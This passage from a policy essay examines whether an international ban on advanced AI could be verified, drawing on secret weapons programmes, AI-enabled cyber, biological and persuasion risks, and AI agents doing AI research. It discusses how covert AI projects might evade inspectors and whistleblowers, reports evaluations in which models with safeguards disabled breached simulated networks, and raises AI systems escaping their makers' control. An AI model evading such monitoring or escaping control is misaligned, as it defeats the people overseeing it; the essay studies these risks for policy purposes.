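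According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret by dividing the work so thoroughly that few people knew more than their own part. It also classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons, because a treaty was about to make the programme illegal.

The first strong hint of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported an accident that October. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring, which they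 had held for months without understanding their significance, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site.

The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and kept investigators out. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, called that explanation plausible as late as 1988. He changed his mind after visits in 1992 and 1993, when he saw autopsy slides and found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

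In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Western leaders and officials then raised it with Moscow as many as fifteen times in little more than a year. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but foreigners had still not seen inside three military laboratories when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

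This record gives little reason to rely on informants. The previous section supposed that each member of a secret team has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, which gives a team of 50 a 40 percent chance of exposure each year. The Soviet programme had 9,000 scientists and produced its first known defector after about 17 years, or roughly one for every 150,000 scientist-years. At that rate, the team's chance of exposure would be 0.03 percent each year. This comparison is rough, since staff numbers grew over time and other informants may remain unknown. The Soviet Union also had closed borders and a powerful secret police, so the chance would surely be higher in an open country.

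### Iraq and Syria

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret effort to enrich uranium that eventually employed thousands of people. Some of them worked in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors visited regularly. One of Iraq's enrichment methods, which used large electromagnets, dated from the 1940s. Other countries had given it up as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it.

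The inspection system largely missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme until 1991, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025). Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War that year gave inspectors much wider powers. An Iraqi engineer who had defected told them about the electromagnets used to enrich uranium, and they seized documents in Baghdad that described work on a bomb. Iraq had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium for one.

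Inspectors later gained broader rights in countries that accept a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. Inspection rights are useful only if governments use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, which may not refuse. Scher noted in June 2026 that no member had ever used this right.

In about 2001, Syria secretly began building a reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, apparently with North Korean help. The builders added extra walls and a false roof to hide the reactor's shape. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was until 2007, when Israel obtained photographs taken inside. Israel destroyed the reactor that September, before it had begun operating. A data centre disguised as a factory would be similarly hard to identify from satellite images.

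### A black market and a state that walked out

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and helped Pakistan build its bomb. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and dealers in several countries. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, and in October 2003 the authorities seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

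Libya bought thousands of parts and drawings of a bomb but never came close to building one. Iran and North Korea had more engineers of their own and made better use of what they bought. A state that smuggles in chips would also need people who know how to use them.

North Korea shows that a determined state can leave a treaty and go on to test the weapons it bans. It joined the NPT in 1985, but in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The United Nations then imposed increasingly strict sanctions, but they did not stop the programme.

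According to Laderman, Gough and colleagues (2026) in *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes*, North Korea went from early devices to a claimed hydrogen bomb in six tests over eleven years. China conducted 45 tests. The paper credits a "late-mover advantage", since North Korea could follow a path that others had already explored. A shortage of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium still limits the number and types of bombs North Korea can make.

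Denying chips to a country outside an AI ban could slow it in the same way. But a project can reuse its chips for many training runs and copy the resulting models, whereas a bomb uses up its fissile material. The world has also survived a small North Korean nuclear arsenal, but by the reasoning of MIRI's draft, it could not survive even one hostile superintelligence.

### How often do secret programmes come to light?

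The table gives approximate dates for five cases, including Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that made the nerve agent sarin.

| Programme | Start | Exposure | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (expanded programme) | End of 1971 | 1989 | 17 |
| Khan's foreign sales | 1987 | 2003 | 16 |
| Iraq's secret enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | 10 |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 |
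| Aum Shinrikyo's weapons | 1990 | 1995 | 5 |

In these five famous cases, strong evidence emerged after a median of ten years, though suspicion sometimes began much earlier. A hidden project with 1,600 chips would need only one year to match GPT-4's training run. The cases can't provide a detection rate, because the list leaves out any programme that nobody ever found.

A hypothetical example shows how badly relying on known cases can mislead. Suppose 20 governments each run a secret programme for five years and then destroy the evidence, and each programme has a 10 percent chance of exposure every year. About eight would be exposed, after an average of 2.8 years, and the other twelve would escape detection. If all 20 had kept running until they were exposed, exposure would have taken ten years on average. A historian who knew only about the eight might wrongly conclude that investigators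 catch cheats quickly.

Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, tried to measure from Cold War archives how accurately intelligence agencies assessed other countries' nuclear programmes. In an article for Good Authority, he reports that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He also reports that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

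His figures measure how accurate the estimates were, not what share of secret programmes was detected. An agency can score well by correctly judging many countries that never wanted a bomb, yet still miss an important programme. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, for example, the CIA missed Israel's reactor at Dimona, and other agencies did worse.

Bollfrass also found that intelligence agencies judged programmes more accurately where international inspections were stricter, even though inspectors were only checking declared sites. The agencies' estimates were worse, Bollfrass found, for programmes that relied on imports, although foreign purchases should leave a trail. British and American intelligence agencies were watching Khan buy equipment and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

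Another way to judge a monitoring system is to estimate how large a violation could escape it. Negotiators need this estimate most, and making it doesn't require a complete list of past cheats. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) attempts it for hidden nuclear stockpiles and secret production. Scher's guess that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring is an early attempt at such an estimate for AI.

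Detection also tends to improve after a failure. Allison and Herzog point out that the discovery of Iraq's programme led to stronger inspection rules, and that Khan's network prompted better analysis of trade and shipping data. By contrast, technology that helps the hider often improves steadily because companies develop it for ordinary customers. In their model of this race, detection starts well ahead, but they chose the starting values for illustration. Even without the model, the historical pattern is worrying for an AI ban, because its inspectors would begin with no failures of their own to learn from and might not be able to tolerate a big one.

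### The false finding about Iraq in 2003

Investigators can also wrongly conclude that a programme exists. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, while experts at the Energy Department thought they were for ordinary rockets. Claims about mobile germ laboratories came largely from one defector, who had made them up.

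After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no weapons stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq's earlier deception had made it easier to believe the accusation that it was still hiding weapons. Intelligence agencies knew they had missed a real programme before 1991, so they were more inclined to treat weak evidence as a sign of another.

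Inspectors on the ground did better. By early March 2003, after more than three months of visits, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later. Inspectors could clear a country wrongly accused of secret AI development only if its accusers waited for their findings and accepted them.

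The Soviet case also shows that a country can suspect a secret programme that does not exist. Soviet officials reportedly doubted that other countries would give up biological weapons, although the United States had announced the end of its programme in 1969. American agencies had used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the work was continuing. Leitenberg doubts that this deception affected the Soviet decision to cheat. Soviet spies never found the supposed American programme, but supporters of the Soviet programme could claim that private companies had taken over the American work.

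*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, an archival study of assessments of India and Argentina, finds that intelligence agencies did not habitually exaggerate the risk of new nuclear powers unless they expected an arms race. Two countries are a small sample. The United States and China would also enter an AI ban as rivals who had just been racing each other, so their agencies may exaggerate the risk that the other side is secretly developing AI.

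A false accusation can also discredit a true one. In the 1980s the American government blamed Moscow for the Sverdlovsk deaths and accused Soviet allies of spreading a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators later found the yellow rain charge unsubstantiated, which probably made Meselson and others more sceptical of the Sverdlovsk charge.

### Is AI easier to hide?

| Feature | Earlier weapons | AI under a ban | Who benefits |
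|---|---|---|---|
| Size of site | Uranium and plutonium plants are large, germ laboratories can be small | 1,600 chips fit in a warehouse, 100,000 need as much power as a smelter | Inspector for large projects, hider for small ones |
| Special materials | Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium | Training needs chips from a few factories, but buyers already own millions | Inspector for new chips, hider for old ones |
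| Civilian uses | Common in biology, narrower in nuclear technology | The same chips and skills serve thousands of businesses | Hider |
| Number of experts | 9,000 scientists in the Soviet programme | Perhaps a few hundred critical people | Both |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material, but germs can multiply | Anyone with the weights can copy a model | Hider |
| Visible test | Sensors worldwide can detect a nuclear explosion | Developers can test a model in private | Hider |

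Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because producing them takes large plants or releases detectable traces, while a small laboratory can assemble a bomb. AI chips would play the same role under an AI ban as these materials do in nuclear inspections. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, though he stresses that this number is speculative.

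Civilian demand is a bigger obstacle to a ban on AI development than it was to bans on most weapons. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop AI and earn money from it. Scher compares the roughly $10 billion market for the ozone-depleting gases that the Montreal Protocol banned with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap because it compares sales with share value, but a ban on AI development would clearly threaten much larger commercial interests than the Montreal Protocol did.

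Because there are few experts, inspectors have fewer people to watch but also fewer potential informants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists keeping the organisation small as one way to evade a whistleblower programme.

The greatest advantage for anyone hiding an AI project may be that it needs no visible test. North Korea's nuclear tests showed other countries how far its weapons programme had come. A secret AI project could measure its progress just as well without any outward sign, so other governments might not know that it had succeeded until someone used the system.

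On most of these features, AI resembles biological weapons more than nuclear ones, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet programme. An AI ban that relied on promises and informants would be about as weak. The main difference is that AI needs chips, which can't be produced in a laboratory as pathogens can. Strict control of chips would bring a ban closer to the nuclear system, which has kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, although it failed to detect Iraq's secret programme for a decade and couldn't stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons.

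### Could a drug cartel build advanced AI?

A reader commenting on a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post about covert projects objected that Latin American cartels have plenty of money, take an interest in unusual technology and are hard to defeat. He argued that a ban would leave many chips without a lawful use, and that a surprising number of AI researchers might defect to anyone who let them continue their work. In his view, a cartel might see superintelligence as a way to gain a decisive advantage if everyone else had stopped developing it.

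MIRI called this a non-trivial problem in its reply but disputed several of the assumptions. The draft lets owners keep using monitored chips to run existing models, so there would be no glut of useless chips. Governments would crack down on smuggling and recruitment, as they do with terrorist groups. Few people know how to build frontier AI, and social pressure would discourage most of them from joining a cartel.

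Aum Shinrikyo is a useful test of whether money and recruits are enough for a secret weapons programme. The sect had more than 10,000 followers, including trained scientists, and some estimates put its wealth at around $1 billion. It bought chemicals and equipment through its own companies, and Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation.

The sect's attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax failed. Its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines, and neither agent is known to have killed anyone. Its chemists did make sarin, whose basic chemistry had been known since the 1930s. The sect built a plant to produce it by the ton but never reached that output. Members killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and police at first suspected an innocent resident. That autumn, investigators found traces linked to sarin near the sect's compound,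 but police did not raid it until March 1995, two days after the sect's attack on the Tokyo subway killed at least 13 people and injured thousands.

Aum's failures support MIRI's point about know-how. The work required practical skill, or tacit knowledge, much of which was missing from published science and could not be quickly bought. But the sect was erratic and pursued many weapons at once, so a more disciplined group might have done better. AI developers also get faster feedback than weapons makers, because they can run a program that fails and try again without endangering themselves or alerting neighbours, and much of the code they need is public.

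The richest criminal groups, such as large cartels, might be able to afford the 1,600 chips in the earlier example even if scarcity raised prices tenfold. Cartels also have smuggling routes and officials on their payroll, and they have built semi-submersible boats to carry cocaine.

The need for expertise is a less certain barrier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests. MIRI's post gives a gut estimate that training methods would still improve at about a third of the current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped work. A cartel could therefore try to recruit from a much wider group than the few hundred people inspectors would watch most closely.

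The sarin case suggests that a rich group can follow a known method, though badly and at some cost. A cartel that hired competent engineers could probably repeat a published training run of modest size. Superintelligence would be much harder to build because nobody has a working method to copy. The cartel would have to make new discoveries with smuggled chips while several governments hunted for it.

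A cartel would also have little reason to try. Like the extortion gang mentioned at the start, it would probably get more use from an open-weight model that helps with fraud or hacking than from a system that might kill its makers too.

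## What harm could a group do with a semi-capable system?

A cartel, sect or government that settles for an existing model may still have a dangerous tool. Test scores alone can't show how dangerous it is, because a model can score well and still be of little use to the people who have it. Experiments can directly measure how much a model helps by comparing people who have it with people who have only the internet, but few have been done. Reports of real attacks show what criminals and governments have done with AI, but usually not whether they would have failed without it.

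### Cyberattacks in tests

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

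AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts at the first range. That version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, an attack on an industrial control system, which the first version had failed to finish. Ten attempts per range are too few for exact comparisons. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent on the first range and from 7 to 65 percent on the second.

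Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. The model began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. AISI therefore built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one of them, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design and build. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This result is much clearer than the earlier ones, since a model that failed one run in four would have a 3 percent chance of completing 12 in a row.

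The test conditions still favoured the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A fault in the range's router also let the models reach protected systems that they should have had to break into first.

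Other features of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that models got further the more computing power they used on each attempt, with no sign of levelling off.

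Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

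Progress has been fast. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI can no longer measure progress well because it has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and both models complete nearly all of them.

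### Cyberattacks in the world

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so the best evidence comes from real cases. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in for four to six important decisions in each attack.

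The group was probably already capable of such attacks, so it mainly gained labour. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and outside researchers complained that it published too few technical details for them to check its account.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in August 2025, describes a case that is better evidence of how AI can help a small group. One criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep it private. Anthropic did not say how many victims paid.

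By late 2026, attackers no longer needed an account with an AI company to automate much of this work. On 22 October, the European Commission detected the first signs of an attack that reportedly disrupted its payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days. The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source hacking platform that the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

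In November attackers also breached the Canadian government's system for export permits and forced some services of Britain's welfare department offline. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that both governments said the attackers had used AI, but that Canada did not link the attacks to one another or name a culprit. Canada said that many of the techniques were already well known, and that AI helped attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster. We can't tell from these reports how well the attackers would have done without AI. The known damage was days or weeks of disruption, which is serious but far from catastrophic.

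Low costs could make even an unreliable system profitable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If, for illustration, only one in 200 runs at that price breached a real network, each breach would cost about $34,000, a small fraction of the largest ransoms in the Claude extortion case. The attacker would still have to get a first foothold, collect the money and avoid arrest, and AI may help less with those tasks.

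A group that wanted to avoid a provider's monitoring would need an open-weight model and its own chips. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If 16 undeclared H100s together processed an illustrative 1,000 tokens a second, they could complete about one such run a day. The chip cap in MIRI's draft would therefore limit how many targets a group could attack at once, but would do little to protect any single target.

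### Biological and chemical weapons

AI models have known a lot about biology for some time. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) tested experts and AI models on difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22 percent of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent.

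People also write better plans with a model's help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model without safeguards averaged 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet. The trial was small, and producing a working weapon takes much more than a good plan.

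*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether that help carries over to laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet, and gave both groups a series of tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

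Only four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the uncertainty is wide. By a rough calculation, the true effect of AI could be anywhere from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI nearly doubles a novice's chance of success. The AI group did better in four of five individual tasks, and a combined analysis estimated that AI raised success in a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. As of October 2026, nobody had published a similar trial with newer models.

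Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a newer model in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own model, and no experiment has tested it with actual well-resourced threat actors.

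The two findings are compatible because they concern different people as well as different models. A novice who can't handle cells properly may fail however good the advice is. A trained team with a proper laboratory already has that skill and may be stuck on a question that a model can answer. If this is the right explanation, AI currently adds more to the danger from organisations with money and scientists than from individuals.

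The public evidence on chemical weapons is thinner. In 2022 researchers at a drug company reported that their software had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours, but they didn't make any of them. Aum Shinrikyo's difficulty was making sarin in quantity, not designing a molecule. A model can advise on production but can't supply the materials, equipment or careful workers.

No biological or chemical attack is publicly known in which AI made an important difference. This is only mildly reassuring because such attacks are rare. If serious attempts normally happened once a decade, the chance of seeing none in two years would be 82 percent. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance would still be 67 percent. Governments will therefore have to rely on experiments much more for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, where new cases appear every month.

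### Persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a paper by researchers from AISI and Oxford University, compared AI systems with debate champions and professional charity canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money. The donation result is more important because donors had to give up money, which changing a survey answer doesn't require.

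A fraudster faces obstacles that researchers in such an experiment do not. Study participants have agreed to take part, but a stranger may ignore a fraudster's message. The researchers were also asking for legitimate donations, whereas someone asked to move their savings may consult a relative or a bank.

AISI also took part in an earlier study, published in *Science*, that tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. Models became up to 51 percent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 percent more persuasive when given better instructions. These methods increased persuasiveness more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the listener, but they also made its claims less accurate.

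A ban on large training runs would do little to reduce this danger. Post-training of this kind can make a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading closed model of 2024. Such a run should usually use less than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft requires a report.

Criminals already use AI for persuasion, though nobody knows how well it works for them. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a chatbot that had more than 10,000 users a month and helped them write messages for romance scams. It also describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies. Some of them could not write basic code or professional English without it. This is a clear case of uplift because the model gave them skills they lacked instead of only saving them time.

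### A sect, a criminal group and a sanctioned state

An AI system could do most of its harm by helping experts, even if it improves beginners' chances by a larger factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises a beginner's chance of carrying out an attack from 1 to 3 percent and an expert team's from 40 to 60 percent. The beginner's chance triples, while the team's rises by only half. If 100 beginners and five expert teams each try once, AI adds an average of two successful attacks by beginners and one by experts. Most of the added harm would then come from the experts if each of their attacks did more than twice as much damage as a beginner's.

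The table gives a rough judgment of how much more harm three groups could do with a semi-capable system, leaving aside the risk that they lose control of it.

| Group | Cyberattack | Biological and chemical weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sect with money and some scientists | Large, if it has no hackers of its own | Uncertain, possibly large | Moderate, for recruiting and raising money |
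| Criminal group | Large, through more victims per hacker | Little use | Large, for fraud |
| Sanctioned state | Small in skill, large in scale | Small beside its own laboratories | Large, for fake employees and propaganda |

A **sect** that wants mass death is the most worrying user of biological knowledge, because it has no reason to hold back. Aum Shinrikyo had wealth and trained scientists, so it was closer to the well-resourced groups in Anthropic's warning than to Hong's novices. An open-weight model could have answered its members' questions without alerting a supplier or the police, but the sect's erratic leaders could still have ignored good advice.

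A **criminal group** usually wants money and has little use for weapons that would provoke a massive police response. The NCSC considers AI unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Attacks made for money can still kill people if the victims include hospitals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, the agency expects criminals to use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028.

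A **sanctioned state** such as North Korea starts with much more skill. The FBI blames its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. They would learn little from a semi-capable system, but it would let them attack more targets with the same staff. Microsoft has seen hackers linked to North Korea and China using ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). A state might also use a legal model to steal money, then spend it on smuggled chips to build an illegal one.

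### Would a ban help or hurt defenders?

A ban would freeze the supply of open-weight models, which would hold back most attackers but also stop defenders from getting better models. The effect on security depends largely on whether defenders can use a long period with the same tools better than attackers can.

If AI development were frozen, defenders could probably fix all the software flaws that existing models can find. Suppose a program has 100 such flaws, and each thorough search finds half of those that remain. After eight rounds of search and repair, there would probably be none left, and an attacker with the same model would find nothing. Without a freeze, if a new model that could find another 100 flaws appeared every few months, the defenders would have to start again each time.

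Existing models are good enough to help defenders find security flaws. AISI tried several leading models on a test copy of its own systems, and all of them found problems worth fixing. The draft would stop new research on general-purpose training, but engineers could still build better security tools around existing models. Attackers could improve their tools too, but they can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired.

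Many organisations don't make the repairs. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blames the growing danger less on new kinds of attack than on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. They keep outdated systems running and put off upgrades to save money. In 2026 the NCSC sent 110,000 notices and alerts about a single group of flaws in software written in the web language PHP. A freeze would give slow organisations more time, but they would also need money and staff. In October 2026 the British government announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre to find exposed systems.

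Models may also be better at attack than at defence. A test by the security company Simbian found that leading models are far from able to work as defenders on their own, according to SecurityBrief US. Simbian has a commercial interest, so its result needs independent confirmation. If the result is right, a ban might preserve an imbalance that better models would have corrected. It is equally possible that better models would have made it worse, and AISI's results show no sign that attackers' progress was about to slow.

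Without a ban, early access to new models gives defenders only a short advantage. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders time to prepare. Less than a month later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A ban could prolong defenders' advantage over ordinary criminals, but it would not protect anyone from a government that secretly trained a better model, because defenders would have only older models to work with.

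The advantage also depends on the ban starting before open models match Astra. If it started later, any group with enough hardware could have such abilities for as long as the ban lasted.

A freeze would help more clearly against biological weapons. Defences such as vaccines, better ventilation and checks on orders for synthetic DNA take years to put in place and depend only partly on the newest general-purpose models. If current models still give novices little help, a freeze could keep it that way while governments build those defences. The draft would still allow AI research on drugs, although some medical advances might come more slowly.

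A freeze would come too late to do much about AI persuasion, because existing models already outperform professional persuaders. People would have to rely on protections that also work against human fraudsters, such as banks delaying unusual payments and employers meeting new staff in person.

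## Could a semi-capable system speed up a hidden project or escape its makers' control?

A group that doesn't want to attack anyone could still cause great harm with a semi-capable system. It could use the system for AI research and build a forbidden model sooner than inspectors expect. It could also lose control of the system, which might then do damage without being told to.

### How much AI research can AI systems do?

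AI companies now give much of their own research work to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code editors. Anthropic rates this work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, Claude "leads," meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at that level rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. By then, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any moment. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

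These figures measure who does the work, not how fast the field advances. If agents finish a quarter of the tasks instantly, the other three-quarters still take as long as before. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. It also acknowledges that the industry has no standard way to measure automation and that using AI systems to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

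OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports heavy use of agents that still depend on people. The company calculates that its research agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in mid-August. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

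*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could manage a whole research project. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would any submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

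The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were much like the original authors'. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

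Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written the submissions. Newer models may do better. In a comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. But making one good decision is easier than noticing, days into a project, that the whole approach has failed.

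A hidden project could therefore use agents to replace many of its engineers, but it would still need a few experienced researchers to choose the questions and recognise dead ends. A smaller staff would be easier to recruit and would include fewer people who might inform on the project. Inspectors would have more reason to concentrate on the few hundred leading experts, since agents can't yet replace them.

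### Why doesn't progress feed on itself yet?

If better AI does better research, it could produce still better AI, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate when this would make progress speed up without any growth in staff or computing. Their condition suits a hidden project well, because such a project can't easily add either:

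return to research × research gain per unit of AI ability × ability gain from better methods > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because training methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at about 6.5, using Epoch AI's index of model ability. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent.

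The actual gain appears to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which the index had risen by about 16 points. That works out to 9 percent per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4 percent per point.

Below the threshold, AI still helps, but a project with fixed staff and chips would slow down as good ideas became harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their calculation is very rough because companies publish little about how they divide their research spending. They also think the gain per point is rising, so the threshold could be close.

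Agents may also run out of easy improvements. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results came from a single run, so the exact stopping point is unreliable. Some improvements also have a limit. For instance, if a program already uses half of a chip's speed, optimizing it can at most double its speed.

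### What could a project do with 1,000 or 10,000 chips?

AI agents that do research need chips too, and a chip running an agent can't train a model at the same time. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000. At $3 per chip-hour, $600 pays for about eight chips running around the clock, and $7,000 pays for about 97. These chip counts are probably too high, because OpenAI valued the output at its retail prices.

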